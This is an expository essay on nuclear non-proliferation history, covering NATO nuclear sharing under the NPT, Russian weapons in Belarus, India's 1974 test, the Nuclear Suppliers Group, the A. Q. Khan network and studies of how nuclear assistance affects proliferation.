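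A veto over the use of weapons did even less to prevent the spread of knowledge about them. In December 1964 Harold Wilson's new government proposed replacing the MLF with an Atlantic Nuclear Force, with permanent American and British vetoes. In the House of Lords the next day, according to the UK Parliament record, Lord Kennet accepted that this plan created no new centres of control, but he also took up the Soviet complaint about German technicians and the Polaris warhead. He asked the government how it would prevent such "technical proliferation" if the complaint was justified, and whether land-based missiles such as Minuteman and Pershing would raise the same problem.

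Kennet's worry was reasonable, since a veto on firing does not protect a weapon's design. According to Shaker, people who talked privately with Soviet officials thought the officials' fear of this was real. The owner can guard against it by having its own staff keep and service the warheads while allies handle only the aircraft or missiles. This separation is much easier to maintain with bombs in a guarded vault than with weapons aboard a jointly crewed ship.

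### How the treaty settled it

In March 1966 the United States proposed defining control as the right or ability to fire a nuclear weapon without a concurrent decision by an existing nuclear power. The American delegate explained that this decision had to be explicit and made at the time, so a general approval given in advance would not be enough. The Soviet Union objected that under this definition a state could physically and legally possess nuclear weapons and still not count as a nuclear power. In its view, the existing power's veto limited the use of weapons that had already spread.

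The Soviet draft, by contrast, was too restrictive. It would have ended the training of allied forces on American weapons and the 1964 agreement under which NATO members shared atomic information. It would probably also have ended the Nuclear Planning Group, the committee that gave allies a say in strategy. Nepal's delegate, who disliked all military alliances, thought that the draft looked like an ideal solution but that it failed to account for existing alliances.

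By late 1965 British ministers were looking for a way to settle the dispute over the MLF. Lord Henderson noted that two years of Western efforts had failed to persuade Moscow that the force would not lead to dissemination (UK Parliament, 1965). The United States and the Soviet Union reached a compromise around the time of the Soviet foreign minister's visit to Washington in October 1966. The United States dropped the MLF, and the Soviet Union stopped demanding an end to existing arrangements. The Americans gave up little, because most allies had already lost interest in the MLF.

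The final text bans the transfer of both weapons and control over them, without defining control. Having both bans matters because a fleet owned jointly with West Germany would have been a transfer of weapons even under a permanent American veto. Keeping a bomb in an American vault at a German air base involves neither kind of transfer, because the Americans still have the bomb and the power to fire it. The treaty does not mention stationing, training or consultation.

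The United States set out this reading in written answers to its allies' questions. Secretary of State Dean Rusk attached them to a letter to the President dated 2 July 1968, the day after the treaty opened for signature. According to these answers, allies may consult and plan together, and the United States may keep nuclear weapons on their territory, since this involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty would no longer be controlling. A future federal Europe could inherit British or French nuclear status only if it ran its own defence and the related foreign policy.

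American officials had already shown the answers to the Soviet Union and to key members of the Geneva committee. None of them objected, though this did not amount to agreement. One official explained that the Soviets could hardly be expected to endorse arrangements whose details the United States kept secret. The American interpretation applied to both blocs. When asked whether the treaty would stop the Soviet Union from putting missiles in Cuba again, an American official said it would not, provided the Soviets kept control of them, but that the United States would still react as it had in 1962.

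Under the two-key system, some hosts also had a right to veto the use of weapons based on their soil. Shaker argues that this veto does not give the host control, because the host can prevent a launch but cannot order one.

### Stationing and wartime release

Many non-aligned states disliked this outcome. Yugoslavia had called stationing a form of proliferation in 1965, and India regretted that the treaty did not cover stationing. Tanzania doubted that NATO's deployments were compatible with non-proliferation. Another delegation asked how anyone could guarantee that host countries would not get access to the weapons.

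The objection to stationing fails as a reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no clause banning it. The Soviet Union had accepted that omission. Governments knew how to write such a ban, because the Latin American treaty of 1967 had just forbidden its parties to allow the storage, installation or deployment of nuclear weapons on their territory.

Release in wartime is a harder case, and non-aligned states have pressed it since the treaty came into force. If the President authorised an attack, American guards would hand over a bomb and an allied pilot would take off with it. The pilot's air force would then have the bomb and the means to use it. The American definition of 1966 might have permitted this, because the United States would have made a concurrent decision to fire. But that definition is not in the treaty, and it would not have exempted the handover from the separate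 ban on transferring the weapon itself.

Handing over a weapon for a single flight still counts as a transfer. In 1967 the United Arab Republic proposed adding "in any form whatsoever" to Article I, and its delegate explained that a transfer might be temporary or convey only some of the attributes of ownership. The American and Soviet delegates replied that the article already ruled out proliferation in every form. The United States also came close to conceding the point in its answers to allies, which said only that no transfer would take place before a decision to go to war.

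So the defence of wartime release depends on the claim that the treaty would no longer apply. This claim has some merit, because the treaty's preamble gives the danger of nuclear war as its first reason, and a rule meant to prevent such a war arguably loses its purpose once one begins. Shaker thinks releasing the weapons would very probably end the treaty anyway.

But the text has no exception for war. It allows a party to withdraw, but only after three months' notice, which is far too slow for a crisis. The American wording also refers to a decision to go to war, which could come before any nuclear explosion, and a war in Europe would not obviously release Mexico or Japan from their promises. In 1985 the treaty's members agreed that Articles I and II were central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". On the text alone, the objection is stronger than the reply.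 The reply relies on an understanding between the treaty's sponsors and some of their allies, in which most other parties had no say.

### Russian weapons in Belarus

In March 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range and are meant for military targets, in Belarus. Belarus had joined the treaty thirty years earlier as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Putin said that Russia would not hand the weapons over and was only doing what the United States had long done in Europe. Russia also gave Belarus missile launchers and helped to adapt some Belarusian aircraft, so the arrangement resembles NATO's quite closely.

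The Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, came to Belarus later. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) describes how researchers used satellite images to identify a likely site at a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. The researchers believe the missile can carry up to six nuclear warheads or a load of metal darts. Russia released video of the launchers in Belarus on 30 December, according to the Atlantic Council's *Belarus hosts nuclear-capable Russian missiles despite talk of US thaw*. Under the American reading of 1968, a missile without a nuclear warhead is not a nuclear weapon, so Russia could give Belarus the Oreshnik without nuclear warheads and not break Article I.

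Russia appears to have custody of the warheads, though the public evidence is thin. Inquisitr's *Putin Pushes Nuclear Missiles to Europe’s Edge* quotes Kurt Volker, a former American envoy to Ukraine, as saying that Russia keeps command and control wherever the weapons are. Belarus's leader, Alexander Lukashenko, sometimes talks as if they were his. Večernji list's *Lukašenko zaprijetio Orešnikom* reports that in early 2026 he warned neighbouring countries that the Oreshnik could strike them if they interfered with Belarus. If he could order that strike with a nuclear warhead, both Russia and Belarus would be in breach of the treaty. It is more likely that he was making a threat with a weapon Russia controls. International inspectors do not check who has custody of a nuclear power's warheads, in Belarus or in NATO countries.

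Stationing is at least reversible. In November 2026 Lukashenko told a French magazine that he did not rule out the missiles' withdrawal as part of a peace settlement, according to Хартия'97's *Лукашенко допустил вывод российских ракет с ядерным зарядом из Беларуси* (2026). *Атомный призыв* (Фенин, 2026) reports a warning from Russia's foreign ministry that NATO's nuclear missions undermine non-proliferation. Russia can't easily make this a legal complaint while it relies on the same interpretation.

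### The European debate of 2025 and 2026

Doubts about American protection have revived discussion of nuclear sharing in Western Europe. In February 2025, French officials raised the possibility of basing nuclear-armed jets in Germany if American forces left, according to Tiền Phong's *Pháp sẵn sàng dùng 'lá chắn hạt nhân'*. Friedrich Merz, then Germany's opposition leader, had asked Britain and France to extend their nuclear protection.

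President Macron made a version of this official policy on 2 March 2026. France may now temporarily send nuclear-armed aircraft to allied countries, but it will not share decisions about their use, as the Los Angeles Times' *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026) reports. The Associated Press' *As Macron sets out his nuclear doctrine, a look at France's capability* (2026) adds that the French president alone makes those decisions. Ten countries have since joined the plan, according to the Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*. They can take part in exercises and contribute early warning and conventional forces.

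France therefore shares less than the United States does. The table sets the arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | Possession | Control | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Force, as planned in 1964 | The members jointly | The American President with an agreed number of other members | Mixed crews |
| American bombs in Europe, in peacetime | United States | United States, in some cases with a host veto | None |
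| The same bombs after release in war | The ally's air force | Passes in practice to the aircrew, once both governments agree | The ally's pilots |
| Russian weapons in Belarus | Russia, on the available evidence | Russia, on the available evidence | Russian or possibly Belarusian forces |
| French aircraft on allied bases | France | The French president | French pilots |

The American arrangements may also grow. Világgazdaság's *Újabb európai országokhoz helyezne ki atomfegyvereket a NATO többen már alig várják* (2026) lists bases in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Turkey, where the weapons are all in American custody. Towfigh Nia's *NATO aims to expand nuclear deterrence in Europe amid Russian threats* (2026) gives an estimate of about 100 bombs in Europe and says some experts think the United States may have sent more to Lakenheath in England.

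In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Washington was open to basing nuclear-capable aircraft in more countries. Höller (2026) notes in *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* that an agreement was not imminent. Poland and Lithuania then confirmed that they were discussing their role in NATO's deterrent, according to ABC News' *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026). Other officials denied any talks about new American deployments and said governments were preparing for a sudden need to move weapons in a crisis, according to Investor.bg's *НАТО ще модернизира ядрените си способности и ще подобрява планирането*.

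New hosts would not raise a new legal issue in peacetime as long as American troops kept the bombs. But if the hosts' own pilots trained to deliver them, the United States would have more air forces to which it might release a weapon in war. Finland's parliament voted by 125 to 61 in June to lift the country's ban on nuclear weapons, which clears the way for allies to bring them in for its defence. President Stubb says Finland has no plans to host them in peacetime.

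## India's objection and its 1974 test

The American and Soviet dispute over NATO was about what counts as handing over a weapon. India's delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, thought this was the smaller part of the problem. He agreed that nuclear powers should not give weapons away, but he also wanted them to stop making more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let them continue. India refused to sign it in 1968 and exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

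### Trivedi's argument

Trivedi defined his terms in a speech on 31 October 1966, summarised in *First Committee, 1436th Meeting* (1966), a UN General Assembly record. Dissemination meant giving or receiving nuclear weapons and weapon technology. Proliferation covered dissemination and also manufacture, whether a country was making its first weapon or adding to its stock. He thought that transfers and new national programmes both made the world less stable, but that the arms race among the existing nuclear powers was far more dangerous. His treaty would have banned all countries, nuclear or not, from giving, receiving or producing nuclear weapons.

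These definitions resemble Lord Chalfont's, but Chalfont was distinguishing between making a weapon and getting one from someone else, while Trivedi was concerned with whose manufacture the treaty would forbid. Trivedi counted an American factory making a new warhead for an American missile as proliferation. Chalfont did not think a treaty had to stop such production, because no new country had acquired a weapon.

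India also had a causal argument for including the existing powers. Trivedi said in August 1965 that "further proliferation is in fact a consequence of existing proliferation," and he repeated it a month later, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Second Meeting* (1965). The argument was that some countries were debating whether to build a bomb only because others had bombs and were still building more. A treaty aimed only at likely newcomers would therefore not address the cause of proliferation.

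The nuclear powers had once agreed with him, as he often reminded them. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he cited Jules Moch of France and Anthony Nutting of Britain, who had each argued in a UN subcommittee in the 1950s that other countries would join the nuclear arms race unless everyone stopped producing fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons. The United States had also wanted this cut-off to come before a ban on dissemination. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) documents American cut-off proposals from the 1950s and 1960s.

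These quotations are good evidence that India had not invented a new condition to obstruct the treaty, but weaker evidence that the condition was necessary. France had no bomb when Moch spoke, so it had its own reasons for wanting to restrain the countries that did. France and China later tested bombs, as Moch and Nutting might have expected, but nobody can say whether a halt in American and Soviet production would have stopped them.

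Trivedi said that a halt to production was part of the solution, not a concession India was demanding in return for its signature. He called the halt "non-armament" to distinguish it from disarmament, which means reducing existing weapons. He thought every party should accept a halt, but he did not insist that the nuclear powers go first. They could commit at the same time as everyone else, provided they made a real commitment and not a statement of good intentions.

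Trivedi partly conceded a gap in the causal argument. If existing arsenals drive other countries to build their own, halting production is not enough, because those arsenals remain. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), he acknowledged that India's version of the treaty would freeze the nuclear threat without removing it. India would still have faced China's existing bombs, and China had already said it would not sign any such treaty.

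### The case for a limited treaty

Chalfont answered India at the United Nations on 8 November 1966. According to the UN General Assembly First Committee's *First Committee, 1445th Meeting* (1966), he said that the policy mattered more than the dictionary meaning of "proliferation", and that the generally recognised aim was to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to countries that did not have them. Britain also favoured a cut-off, but alongside the treaty or after it. He pointed out that the joint memorandum India had signed that August with the other non-aligned members of the Geneva committee took the same view of the timing, so India was now asking for more than its own group had.

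A year earlier, William Foster of the United States had said that his country had already proposed a cut-off and a freeze on missiles and bombers, and would discuss them whenever the Soviet Union was ready. Until then, he thought, a non-proliferation treaty and a test ban were the most urgent steps governments could realistically take.

Supporters of a limited treaty also argued that it would benefit countries without nuclear weapons. Ponnambalam of Ceylon said that if one country acquired the bomb, its neighbours would want it too, out of fear. He therefore saw renouncing it as "the highest form of security" rather than a sacrifice. But he agreed with India on terminology, and thought "non-dissemination" was a better name for stopping nuclear powers from distributing weapons to others.

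Trivedi replied that realism should apply to everyone. If the nuclear powers could not realistically be expected to stop building, then countries living under a nuclear threat could not be expected to welcome a treaty that made them less secure. In September 1965, Italy had suggested that countries without nuclear weapons renounce them for a fixed period, after which they would be free to acquire them if the nuclear powers had not made satisfactory progress. Trivedi promised to consider this compromise sympathetically.

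Events since then have mostly supported the case for a limited treaty. The nuclear powers kept building warheads until the world had roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, yet only a handful of other countries acquired any. Most treaty members evidently did not need a halt to production to keep their promise. However, many of the countries most able to build a bomb were under American protection, and India was not. India's path fits Trivedi's theory quite well, since China's tests created strong domestic pressure for an Indian bomb.

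### What Article VI conceded

NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) says the treaty's negotiators worried both that the further spread of nuclear weapons might cause wars and that a superpower build-up might lead to accidental or unauthorised use. But the joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble.

Trivedi told the Geneva committee in September that the ideal remedy would be a specific disarmament programme. He recognised that the nuclear powers would not accept one, so he asked for an article affirming their "solemn resolve" to take meaningful measures, linked to the treaty's review conferences. Mexico had already proposed an article on the subject. Romania wanted precise legal obligations, and warned that without them the treaty would legalise the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states.

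The final treaty gave Trivedi roughly what he had settled for. Under Article VI, every party must negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. This duty is stronger than a hope expressed in a preamble, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that it includes a duty to bring the negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion.

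But Article VI did not meet Trivedi's main demand. It has no deadline and no ban on production, so a nuclear power can keep building weapons while it negotiates. It is also much harder to enforce than Article II, because bad faith in negotiations is harder to prove than a non-nuclear-weapon state's building of a bomb. India dismissed the article as an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it", according to *NPT@50*, a study of Indian government papers by IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi.

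### Why India stayed out

The General Assembly approved the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India's. The papers that IDSA examined date from April 1968 and are more candid than India's speeches.

In a note, M. A. Husain, who had also represented India in Geneva, doubted that India could sustain its complaint about the existing nuclear powers' weapons production, because most governments understood the treaty to be about dissemination. He recommended keeping the complaint anyway, to justify the decision not to sign. He also advised against dwelling on the threat from China, because the nuclear powers might then offer India more security guarantees, and Indians who wanted a bomb would have a stronger case. A committee of senior officials then decided that India should vote for any improvement to the disarmament clauses and say afterwards that it did not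 go far enough.

IDSA concludes that India was using idealism to disguise its national interest. The papers support this for the spring of 1968, but they don't prove that Trivedi was insincere in 1965. In a secret note, *Telegram from Joint Secretary to the Ministry for External Affairs*, Nair (1966) was still discussing what kind of treaty India would be willing to sign, but wanted a clause that would let India withdraw if its supreme national interests were in danger.

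India had a strong strategic reason to refuse, whatever its delegates believed. China had tested its first bomb before the treaty's cut-off date, so the treaty recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state. India could join only by agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### The 1974 explosion

India set up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1948. Weiss writes in *India and the NPT* that the physicist Homi Bhabha was undoubtedly interested in nuclear weapons from the start, though India's public position was very different. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor for Bhabha's laboratory at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States agreed to supply about 21 tons of heavy water for the reactor. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in 1960.

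Heavy water slows neutrons down while absorbing very few of them. A reactor that uses it can therefore run on natural uranium, and its owner doesn't need an enrichment plant. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. India had promised both suppliers to use what they provided for peaceful purposes, but neither contract gave inspectors the right to check.

Indian engineers built a plant at Trombay to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974 they exploded a plutonium device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Heavy water leaks and needs topping up, so there was some doubt about whose water had been in the reactor. The State Department eventually told Congress that American water had very probably been in it.

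India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, a position it had prepared well in advance. In 1967 Trivedi had asked the committee to delete every reference to peaceful explosives from the draft treaty. He said India was "devoutly in favour" of non-proliferation of weapons but equally in favour of proliferating peaceful technology. India had not signed the treaty, so it was not bound by the rule that treats every nuclear explosive like a weapon, and the 1956 contracts did not define "peaceful".

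This defence was legally arguable but not very convincing. Before the test, Canada and the United States had told India that they did not consider a nuclear explosion a peaceful use of what they had supplied. Husain had written in 1968 that the distinction between peaceful and military explosives was "scientifically untenable". Raja Ramanna, who led the team behind the test, told an Indian news agency in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

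After its 1974 test, India did not immediately build an arsenal. IDSA's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* argues that this restraint challenges a basic assumption of non-proliferation policy, that any country able to make nuclear weapons will certainly do so. The restraint lasted until 1998, when India tested again and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state.

The 1974 device was both home-made and the result of a transfer. Indians designed it, separated the plutonium and assembled it, and no foreign government gave them a weapon or any plutonium. But the plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. Canada and the United States had transferred the means to make plutonium and relied on a promise about how India would use them. Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days of the test, but it could not take back the plutonium or the experience Indian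 engineers had gained from the reactor.

Trivedi had argued to the committee in 1967 that uranium mines and reactors were no military danger in themselves, and that inspectors should concentrate on the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. India had its own separation plant at Trombay, but would accept inspection there only if the nuclear powers accepted it at their plants, which they did not.

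### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

After the test, the main exporters of nuclear technology decided to coordinate their rules. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France's presence was important because it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's export rule did not bind it.

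They also worried about sales by two American allies. A Ford administration paper, now in the Ford Library, describes West Germany's decision to sell nuclear fuel facilities to Brazil and France's decision to sell them to Pakistan. The United States generally exported power reactors and low-enriched fuel but not enrichment or reprocessing plants, and until then other major industrial nations had mostly done the same. According to the paper, Washington had failed to foresee the sales and had not managed to talk either ally out of them.

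The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978. They include a "trigger list" of reactors, nuclear materials, heavy water, and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. Before a member approves the export of a listed item, the buyer's government must promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive device, which closes the loophole for "peaceful" explosions. The buyer must also accept international safeguards on the item and get the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive items. Under the guidelines, suppliers should exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology even when a buyer accepts all these conditions.

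In 1992 the group added a second list for dual-use goods. It also tightened the rule for the trigger list by requiring a non-nuclear-weapon state to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards, not just the imported ones. Under this rule India counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it had not exploded a device before 1967. It would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors, so the rule shut it out of most nuclear trade.

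The guidelines are not a treaty. Each member applies them through its own export controls and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Members tell each other when they refuse one, so that a buyer cannot simply try the next supplier. But the group needs consensus to change the guidelines or admit a new member, which gives each of its 48 governments a veto.

### The exception for India in 2008

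In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would resume civil nuclear cooperation. This required an exception to the suppliers' rules. India's foreign secretary made the case for one that year in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and International Security* (Saran, 2005). He argued that India had kept to the main obligations of the treaty without signing it and, unlike some of the treaty's members, had not helped others to get nuclear weapons. He said suppliers had to choose between treating India as a partner in non-proliferation and treating it as a target.

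Saran also promised that India would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology and would support efforts to limit its spread. This was a considerable change from the 1960s, when India objected to a treaty that restrained newcomers more than established powers, a complaint that others now make about proposed "clubs" of leading AI states. By 2005 India had nuclear weapons and was offering to help keep sensitive technology away from countries that did not have it.

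India agreed to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civil ones under safeguards. The suppliers met in Vienna in August 2008 and again in September. Several governments objected at first, including Austria, New Zealand and Ireland, whose resolution had started the treaty process half a century earlier. India's foreign minister then publicly reaffirmed India's voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, and on 6 September the group agreed by consensus to let its members sell trigger-list items to India's safeguarded civil facilities.

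Critics objected that India would decide for itself which facilities were civil. Saran argued that India had no reason to hide civil plants from inspectors if it wanted foreign cooperation for them. His argument doesn't address a separate objection about fuel. India was short of uranium at the time, and if its power stations could run on imported uranium, it could use more of its own for weapons, even if inspectors accounted for every imported kilogram.

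The exception also weakened the incentive to join the treaty, since India gained access to civil nuclear trade, one of the treaty's main benefits, while keeping its weapons. But India had shown no sign of giving up its weapons under the old rules, and the agreement put more of its reactors under inspection.

### India's position in 2025 and 2026

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. China objected that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and because the group decides by consensus, its objection blocked India.

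India remains outside the treaty, so it had no part in deciding the outcome of the 2026 review conference. In October 2025 it abstained on a UN disarmament resolution whose main aim it shared, partly, it said, because the resolution referred to the treaty (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025). India also still uses Trivedi's distinction. *Statement by India during the thematic debate on Nuclear Weapons* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2020) recalls India's 1965 call for a treaty on non-proliferation "as distinct from non-dissemination".

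*Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons* (Ray, 2025) describes India as a "responsible nuclear-weapon State" that will not use nuclear weapons first. It also calls for immediate negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, which is close to what Trivedi wanted in the 1960s. In 1967 such a treaty would have left five countries with nuclear weapons and India without any, whereas today India could keep its arsenal unless the treaty also covered existing stocks.

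## The Khan network and what transferred know-how is worth

India's 1974 test gave Pakistan a strong reason to build a bomb. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, stole designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium and took them home. His network later sold versions of them to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The buyers had very different results, so the network's history is useful evidence of how much transferred know-how is worth.

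### How Pakistan got its designs

Khan was a metallurgist with a doctorate from a Belgian university. According to the Nuclear Museum's timeline, he started working on enrichment technology in the Netherlands in 1972. His employer was a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium for power stations. His colleague Frits Veerman, a technician, noticed that Khan kept asking for more information and had confidential material at home. Veerman warned his superiors, who did not listen, and later lost his job.

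Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with the designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers. The list may have been as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could not yet make many of the parts and Khan now knew which European companies to ask for them. The next year the government set up an enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, which Khan ran.

The stolen designs were a poor starting point. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, writes that Urenco had abandoned this type of centrifuge, and that the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. They did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistani engineers had been planning a simpler machine, and switching to Khan's design delayed them. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to finish its centrifuge, while countries that developed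 simple centrifuges on their own took an average of two.

Pakistan also had help from the Chinese government. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, reports that between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. China had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Article I did not forbid this help. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, eight years before its first test.

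### From buying to selling

Khan's agents had spent years buying parts for Pakistan through companies in many countries. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes how he then used the same network to sell. According to openDemocracy, his first major deal was in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Iran tried to buy the parts and build its own centrifuges, but struggled. It came back in 1993 for machines and components, and dealings continued on and off until about 1999. Iran later told inspectors that it had also been offered items related to making weapon components, but had turned them down.

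North Korea paid at least partly in kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* says Pakistan traded nuclear technology for ballistic missile technology. Khan admitted selling enrichment equipment to North Korea, which denied buying it.

Libya placed the largest order in the 1990s, and the network had to expand to meet it. A Malaysian factory made thousands of centrifuge components. Libya also bought a warhead design. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Libya's purchases as close to a "turn-key" programme, one that the buyer only has to switch on.

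American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. Pakistan's government began its own investigation that year. Its intelligence service raided a plane that Khan had chartered to North Korea but found nothing, and in 2001 President Musharraf made him retire from the laboratory. The Arms Control Association concludes that Khan's clients, not his government, brought him down. In October 2003 Iran, under pressure to prove that it had not made highly enriched uranium, told inspectors that it had foreign suppliers. That month Western governments intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Intelligence agencies had tracked the parts from the factory.

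Libya announced in December that it would give up its programme, and its disclosures exposed more of the network. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Musharraf pardoned him and put him under house arrest. That month President George W. Bush said that all three customers had received designs for both older and more advanced Pakistani centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. Nobody outside the network knows everything it sold. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) names the same three countries and adds "potentially others".

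### Why the treaty had little grip

Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty did not restrict what Pakistan or its citizens sold, but it did bind the buyers. Libya had ratified the treaty in 1975, so buying a weapon design was a very clear breach of Article II. Iran's position was harder to judge because Article IV gives it a right to peaceful enrichment. Its clearest breach was hiding the work from inspectors.

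Most of the middlemen were in countries that had joined the treaty, but its export rule did not cover many of the components because they had ordinary industrial uses. A firm could make them without breaking local law, and perhaps without knowing what they were for. The Malaysian company denied wrongdoing. Malaysia was also outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

In 1967 Nigeria proposed that every party keep its own companies out of forbidden transfers. The proposal was rejected, but it would have covered most of the countries where Khan's suppliers worked. Perkovich (2006), reviewing a book about the network, warned that treating Khan simply as an evil man makes it easy to overlook the gaps in international law that he used.

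It is also unclear how private the network was. Pakistan's government blamed Khan and his associates, but Kroenig calls the transfers state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term", citing evidence that heads of state and army chiefs supported them. The raid on Khan's plane suggests that part of the government either did not know what he was doing or wanted to appear not to know. His access to a state laboratory and to chartered aircraft makes it hard to believe that the network was purely private.

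### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for it. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

States must not support non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, and must pass and enforce laws against such attempts. They must also account for and guard related materials, police their borders, and control exports, transit, re-exports and the financing of such trade.

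Khan's known customers were governments, so a ban on arming non-state actors would not have stopped his sales. The duty to control exports is more relevant because it is meant to prevent proliferation whoever the buyer is. It also does not depend on whether Khan was a non-state actor, which the resolution defines as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. That definition might not fit him, but a Malaysian or German supplier needs an export licence either way.

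The resolution has led to new export-control laws, including Pakistan's in 2004 and Malaysia's in 2010. By 2022 about 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the Council's committee at least one report on their measures. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032. However, a report does not show that customs officers can recognise a centrifuge part. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them, and the committee cannot punish a country that has none. CNAS's *7 Things America Can Do to Counter International Nuclear Threats* (2019) called the wider effort to close the gaps Khan had exploited "woefully lagging".

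### Kroenig's study of sensitive assistance

Controls on transfers are more useful if transfers lead to weapons. Kroenig tested whether they do, using data on every state from 1945 to 2000. He recorded whether each had ever received "sensitive" assistance from another state, which he defined as help with designing or building weapons, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries had received such assistance, including three (China, Israel and Pakistan) of the nine that acquired nuclear weapons in this period.

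Kroenig then used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will get them at a given time and how much each factor changes that risk. The main version covered 156 countries and controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. Sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711 per cent, to about eight times the original level. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338 per cent. When Kroenig compared recipients only with similar countries that had received no help, the increase was more than 1,200 per cent.

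These are increases in a very small baseline risk. Eight of the twelve recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Algeria, still have no nuclear weapons. Industrial capacity also had a much larger effect than assistance, multiplying the risk by about thirty.

The percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on three countries. Kroenig reports in a note that the result holds if he removes any one of China, Israel and Pakistan, but loses statistical significance if he removes any two. He does not find this surprising, since only one success would remain. A different decision by France or China in a couple of cases could therefore have changed the finding.

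Suppliers also choose whom to help. France and China may have picked partners that were already determined and fairly capable, and so more likely than most to succeed anyway. Kroenig addresses this by comparing similar countries, but he can judge similarity only by what his data cover, and determination is hard to measure. He also presents Egypt as a country that failed because it could not find a supplier, yet his own list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing in 1980.

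His definition leaves out some important transfers. India counts as unassisted because the research reactor and heavy water it received are not classed as "sensitive", and Khan's theft from Urenco does not count as assistance to Pakistan. The study is good evidence that deliberate help from a government matters, but it provides little evidence about leaks and theft.

### Fuhrmann on civilian help

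Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries, covering ordinary cooperation of the kind Canada gave India. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. A civil programme trains engineers and brings in equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to a government that feels threatened.

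Fuhrmann later developed the argument in the book *Atomic Assistance*. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, he argues that suppliers give nuclear aid to strengthen alliances, limit their adversaries' influence or secure oil, and that they inadvertently spread weapons by doing so. His cases include American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet aid to Libya from 1975 to 1986.

Kroenig's data suggest the opposite. In his analysis, countries that received foreign help building a research or power reactor seemed less likely to get the bomb, although the result was statistically significant only in some versions of the model. He suggested that the treaty's bargain might be working, with countries giving up weapons in return for civil technology. Kroenig was also one of four critics who responded to Fuhrmann in *International Security* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010, in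 *Correspondence*).

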